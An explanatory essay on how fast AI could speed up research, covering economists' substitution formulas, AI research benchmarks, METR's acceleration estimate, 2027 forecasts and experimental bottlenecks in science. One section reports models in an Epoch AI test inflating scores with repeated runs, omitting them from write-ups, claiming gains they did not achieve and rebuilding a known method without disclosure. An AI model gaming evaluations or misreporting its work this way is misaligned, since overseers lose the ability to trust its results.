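Past growth in computing power and labour is also evidence against the simplest version of the formula. One commenter estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the two substituted for each other as poorly as a ρ of −0.4 implies, labour should by now be a severe bottleneck and more computing power nearly useless, but companies keep buying more. The author found this persuasive, though less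 so if *K* counts only near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

Other reasons are weaker. The author rejects values of ρ below about −0.3 because they consider a ceiling below ten implausible, but the dispute is about whether the ceiling is that low. The researchers' sixfold figure was also a guess. Experiments that must run one after another could limit progress even with plenty of processors, and the author accepts this as a real constraint.

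The author settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and says the difference within that range is small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula gives a threefold difference in pace when labour has grown only 1,000-fold. The author gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, without new hardware, a year of software progress will improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation would.

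Forethought later added that some software improvements work well only in larger training runs. It wrote that if progress would be half as fast with computing power held constant, this could "very plausibly block" the explosion.

### What AI does with a budget for experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can already do this kind of research on their own. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after its main training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The models had never seen SDPO. Each received 3,000 hours on graphics processors and a strong existing method to start from, but no internet access.

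GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training and seemed to copy earlier work. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning included the point that this would inflate their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Claude Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

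GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the test, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Claude Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one. As in Ji and colleagues' test with invented systems, more data might not have helped much.

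SDPO is a single method, and Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, cover more ground with 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research. Each task starts with a working method and allows up to 12 hours on an H100 processor. The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the model covers. On one task the starting method solves 11 percent of the problems, so a model that reaches 74 percent scores

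(74 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 71 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4 percent. On tasks about a model's main training, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, and the announcement gives no scores for human researchers, so a score of 30 percent does not mean a model is 30 percent as good as a person. The scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 24.9 percent.

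### What the dates for 2027 rest on

A model that cannot complete a research project can still speed up the people who run one. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this effect in an 11-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

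These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

The report had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". They interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which is about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best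 human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The first milestone falls entirely within the first stage. The second includes scientists' tasks, but an AI could choose and interpret experiments better than any chemist and still have to wait for the results.

Lifland and colleagues reached the first date in several ways:

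| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, restricted to outcomes with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them extend recent trends, mostly from one company, and two use METR's estimate directly. Before the report appeared, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. That is the right procedure if the estimate is correct, but such a surprising estimate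 could be too high. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

The group's forecasts have changed several times in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little, and Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

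Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. But the economists' formula suggests it is too early to expect any. If AI had tripled the amount of research labour, progress would be 1.63 times as fast with a ρ of −0.4 and 1.73 times as fast with a ρ of 0. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes both. The two values of ρ would be much easier to tell apart once labour had grown a hundredfold, because the formula then gives 3.9 and 10 times today's pace.

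## Does the record in physics count for or against a fast takeoff?

After Cornell announced the pendulum result in 2009, some of Yudkowsky's readers argued online about what it implied for machines far more intelligent than people. One thought it should raise expectations, because the program had found a conserved quantity in position and velocity data, a job that would take a person years by hand. This reader granted that the Cornell team had picked an easy system, and compared predicting a superintelligence's abilities from the result to predicting an Olympic sprinter's speed from a crawling baby. But if a simple program could beat people at simple physics by so much, the reader thought it more likely that a superintelligence could think of general relativity after watching an apple for less than a second.

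A sceptic replied that anyone can make a program look clever by giving it 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and letting it find the last one. On this view, the Cornell team had supplied most of the answer before the search began. They had noticed that a few variables describe everything that moves, and had chosen heavy parts and short recordings so that air resistance hardly mattered. They had also told the program to look for something that stays constant, which seldom helps unless you already know where to look. Yudkowsky agreed with the sceptic and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

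The 90 bits were a figure of speech, and the program certainly found more than one bit. By the rough count given earlier, it takes at least 100 bits to single out the double pendulum's energy law. But nobody has counted the bits that went into reducing a swinging object to two angles, so we don't know how much of the discovery was the program's.

Each side also made a prediction. The sceptic predicted that the method would fail if air resistance mattered. It probably would, because a pendulum loses energy to the air, so no short formula in its angle and velocity stays constant. Programs that look for equations of motion can allow for such losses, as Luan and colleagues' program did for a spring with friction. The optimist guessed that existing object-recognition software would be enough to extract physical laws from videos of bouncing balls. Ten years later, Chari and colleagues did nearly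 that with tossed balls, using Eureqa for the last step.

### Small datasets and the work behind them

Supporters of a fast takeoff can point out that many of the successes needed few observations. AI Feynman recovered Coulomb's law from ten data points, and Fasel and colleagues' program picked out the textbook equations for lynx and hare populations from 42 numbers. In Ji and colleagues' tests, only 9 percent of the failed runs had collected inadequate data. If today's programs need so little data, they can argue, a much better reasoner should rarely lack enough.

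But people needed just as little at the same stage. In 1785 Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published three measurements of the force between two small balls with the same kind of charge. The balls pushed each other apart until the twist of a fine wire balanced the force. At separations of 36, 18 and 8.5 degrees, the twist was 36, 144 and 575.5 degrees. Halving the separation exactly quadrupled the force. Between the first and last measurements, the force grew as the separation shrank with an exponent of

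log(575.5/36) / log(36/8.5) = 1.92,

which is close enough to 2 for an instrument that slowly leaked charge.

Three measurements were enough for Coulomb because he already knew so much. Newton's law of gravity had been available as a model for almost a century, physicists had known since the 1730s that there are two kinds of charge, and Coulomb had spent years studying how wires twist. AI Feynman's ten data points correspond to Coulomb's three measurements, and its designers supplied the charges and the distance as columns of numbers. Identifying a law often takes little data once someone has found the right variables and built an instrument to measure them, but the small size of these datasets doesn't show how much work those earlier steps took.

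A supporter of a fast takeoff can answer that science has to do this work only once. AI Feynman used the same few tools (units, symmetries and separable parts) on 100 different equations, so a new law in a well-prepared field might need only a few measurements.

Physics may not have many such laws left to find. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a review by three economists, contrasts "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics". Physicists now have few anomalies, which are observations that existing theory cannot explain. Cleverer analysis cannot extract a better theory from data that the present theory already fits, as with the measurements from the LEP collider. Biologists have far more unexplained data, but it is rarely as clean as two angles and two velocities.

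### Starting from the textbooks

A modern language model has learned the variables, units and known laws of every established science from text, down to the two state variables of a pendulum, so it starts with knowledge that took centuries to build. In PhysGym, a short description of each problem saved the best models 10 to 13 experiments, which is a rough measure of how much such knowledge helps. With this head start, a model could perhaps make further discoveries quickly.

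The difficulty is that a new field may need a concept that nobody has written down. Nineteenth-century engineers had plenty of measurements of steam engines, for example, but no concept of entropy. Suppose an ideal engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat at 227 degrees Celsius, turns 400 into work and gives off 600 at 27 degrees. Heat is not conserved, and dividing each amount of heat by its temperature gives 4.4 and 22, which suggests nothing. On the absolute scale that William Thomson proposed in 1848, the temperatures are 500 and 300 kelvin, and

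1,000/500 = 600/300 = 2.

This ratio is the quantity that Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865.

A symbolic regression program might have found this too, because adding 273 to a temperature is easy for a program that adjusts constants. However, no real engine would have produced the right data. Friction and leaks make every real engine give off more heat than the ideal one. If a real engine gave off 700 joules, the second ratio would be 2.33, and measurements of many engines would show only that the second ratio is always larger than the first. Sadi Carnot had to imagine an engine without losses before anyone could see the equality. The sceptic of 2009 similarly argued that much of the work in understanding motion is realising that things would be simpler in a vacuum.

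Optimists expect AI to make up for this by searching more widely. According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), AI systems can generate families of candidate theories, such as rival theories of gravity, compare them with existing data, and propose experiments to tell the best ones apart. This would help most when the right theory belongs to a family someone can already describe.

Early experience suggests that AI with broad knowledge across fields still needs experts to identify the questions that matter. The physicist Matthew Schwartz built a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude, which then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that these connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

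Scientists seem to divide the work in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring a research direction, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or judge it. These messages show what scientists choose to delegate, which may lag behind what the models can do.

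### Known targets and missing failures

Rediscoveries may be only weak evidence about advanced AI in either direction, because people on both sides would have expected most of them to succeed. Someone expecting a fast takeoff might have given the pendulum program a 95 percent chance of finding a law that its designers already knew, and someone expecting a slow one might have said 90 percent. Its success would then multiply the odds of a fast takeoff relative to a slow one by 95/90, which is about 0.08 bits of evidence.

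Unpublished failures weaken the evidence further. Suppose ten teams try to recover a law, and each has a 30 percent chance of success if such programs are powerful and a 10 percent chance if they are not. One team that promised to publish whatever happened would triple the odds in favour of "powerful" by succeeding. If outsiders hear only about successes, they learn merely that at least one of the ten teams succeeded. The chance of that is

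1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 percent or 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent,

so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. With a hundred teams, a published success would be almost certain either way and would tell outsiders practically nothing. Nobody knows how many attempts at rediscovery went unpublished.

This argument applies well to single demonstrations such as the pendulum, but less well to the rest of the record. The limits on what noisy data can reveal hold for any learner, so they count against Yudkowsky's claim about three frames, but not against a fast takeoff in which machines have good instruments. The tests of language models since 2025 also avoid much of the problem, because they use general-purpose models and invented laws, and they report the failures. In Ji and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra solved far more systems than the conventional methods combined. That is much better evidence about advanced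 AI than another rediscovery of Newton's law, although all the systems were simulations whose designers knew the answers.

### Faster thinking and fewer experiments

Rewriting the first section's formula for the length of a project in terms of shares makes it easier to compare fields. Let *p* be the share of a research cycle that goes on thinking, and let experiments take the rest. If a machine thinks *s* times faster than people and needs *m* times fewer experiments, the whole cycle goes faster by a factor of

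1 / [*p*/*s* + (1 − *p*)/*m*].

If research time is 60 percent thinking and 40 percent experiment, a machine that thinks 100 times faster speeds up research by a factor of 1/(0.006 + 0.4), or about 2.5. If the machine also needs a tenth as many experiments, the factor is 1/(0.006 + 0.04), or about 22. The table shows the speedup for other shares of thinking and experiment.

| Share of thinking / experiment | Thinking 100 times faster | Ten times fewer experiments | Both |
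|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% (pure mathematics) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 94% / 6% (mostly computational) | 14 | 1.1 | 65 |
| 60% / 40% (laboratory science) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 22 |
| 10% / 90% (long trials) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 11 |

When experiments take up most of the research cycle, needing a tenth as much data speeds up discovery far more than thinking a hundred times faster. In the laboratory case, neither improvement helps much without the other.

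The formula also shows what one well-known forecast would require. Agrawal and colleagues recount a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. Even with thinking 100 times faster, this would require cutting the number of experiments by a factor of about 4.3 if experiments make up 40 percent of the cycle, and by a factor of about nine if they make up 90 percent. Making each experiment faster by the same factor would have the same effect.

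The 40 percent is realistic for some fields. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) combined 207,049 research sessions with a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic*, a news report on the study, physical work takes about 40 percent of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science. If AI did everything else, the model predicts three to four times as much output in those fields, and 15 to 16 times as much in computing, mathematics and statistics. The formula above gives at most 2.5 times as much for the fields with 40 percent physical work. The two figures need not agree, because Anthropic's model estimates output for a fixed budget and rests on its own assumptions about costs. If current AI were widely adopted, the model predicts 1.41 times as much output in chemistry and 1.96 times as much in computing. All of these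 output figures are scenarios rather than measured gains.

Working hours probably understate the delay. A biologist might spend two days setting up an experiment on mice and then wait six months for the result. Those six months hardly appear in an estimate of how researchers spend their time, but they would make up most of the remaining time if everything else became instant. For slow experiments, the last row of the table may therefore be a better guide than the third.

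Economists use similar arithmetic for the whole economy. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that thinking accounts for roughly a third of the value of all output. Even if AI did all of it without limit, the other two-thirds would still take as much labour as before, so output would rise by 50 percent, since 1/(2/3) = 1.5. In a related model by Jones and Tonetti, automation speeds up growth so gradually that output is only 4 percent above its old path after 20 years. Both results assume that machines do not soon take over the physical tasks too, which advocates of a fast takeoff dispute.

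### Where checking costs almost nothing

The mathematical results of 2026 show what happens when research needs almost no experiments. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Neither proof required any measurements, and a computer could check every step.

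Some theoretical physics works in the same way. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation in a simplified theory of particles called N=4 super-Yang–Mills. Physicists do such calculations in successive approximations, numbered by loops, and each extra loop makes the work much harder. Von Hippel reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that Claude reached nine loops about a month later. Researchers knew in principle how to do the calculation, but it had seemed to require too much computation. Claude needed no experimental data because the answer follows from the theory's rules.

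These successes are strong evidence that AI can reason very quickly, but weak evidence that it can learn from few observations. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that AI has improved long-standing mathematical bounds by generating many candidates and scoring each at negligible cost. Biomedical tests, by contrast, are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

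*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, and that others will follow to the extent that they find faster ways to check results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. It concludes that choosing what to test, getting physical evidence and validating the results would then become the harder constraints.

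### An AI scientist with simulated instruments

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe trials at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. They built five virtual worlds (chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and one about cause and effect), each with about five rules that do not hold on Earth. An AI scientist had three to six simulated instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. Separate copies of a language model explored the world, proposed hypotheses, chose which to test and ran the experiments.

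GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found. All five worlds were completely observable, so hidden quantities don't explain the missed rules.

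The scoring was also generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world, counted only its best run, and deducted nothing for false rules. A model with an independent 50 percent chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 on average, but its best of three runs would average 3.4. Even so, scores had risen sharply in the six months before June, and stronger models have come out since.

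In a second task, the AI scientist had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds from noisy measurements, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 used about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. When GPT-5.4 could also keep notes on which strategies had worked in earlier attempts, it needed about 22. Simulated experiments take almost no time, but if each took a day in a real laboratory, these averages would amount to about five months, five weeks and three weeks.

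This sevenfold range is one of the few measurements of how much an AI's way of working affects the number of experiments it runs. It is smaller than the tenfold saving in the research-cycle example, and it compares AI systems with each other rather than with a human scientist. The saving also came with worse results, since GPT-5.4 ran 35 experiments and found worse materials on average than Gemini 3.1, which ran 159.

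### More ideas than experiments

A survey of scientists suggests that the delay in research has begun to move from thinking to testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk.

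The scientists came from online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI, and a survey cannot show that AI caused the backlogs. Checking AI's output also takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter.

Researchers use AI least for gathering data, the work that now holds them up. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study, gathering data takes 28.6 percent of research time but accounts for only about 12 percent of research sessions with Claude. Especially few sessions involve data that must be collected physically, such as clinical and biochemical data.

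The backlog of untested ideas can grow without slowing science. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by twelve, but the laboratory still tests eight. If one idea in ten is right, the laboratory makes 0.8 discoveries a month either way. If the AI could also pick out promising ideas, so that half of those tested were right, the laboratory would make four discoveries a month. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues' model of science multiplies a team's productivity at asking questions, having ideas, designing tests and carrying them out, so doubling the quality of the ideas doubles the output even if the tests go no faster.

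Much therefore depends on whether AI supplies better ideas or only more of them. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the ideas are better. Scientists using AI reported more insights from other fields, but also a shift towards safer questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

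Robots could shorten experiments by working through the night and running many samples side by side, but they cannot speed up biological processes such as aging in mice. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that physical ones can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Physical automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.
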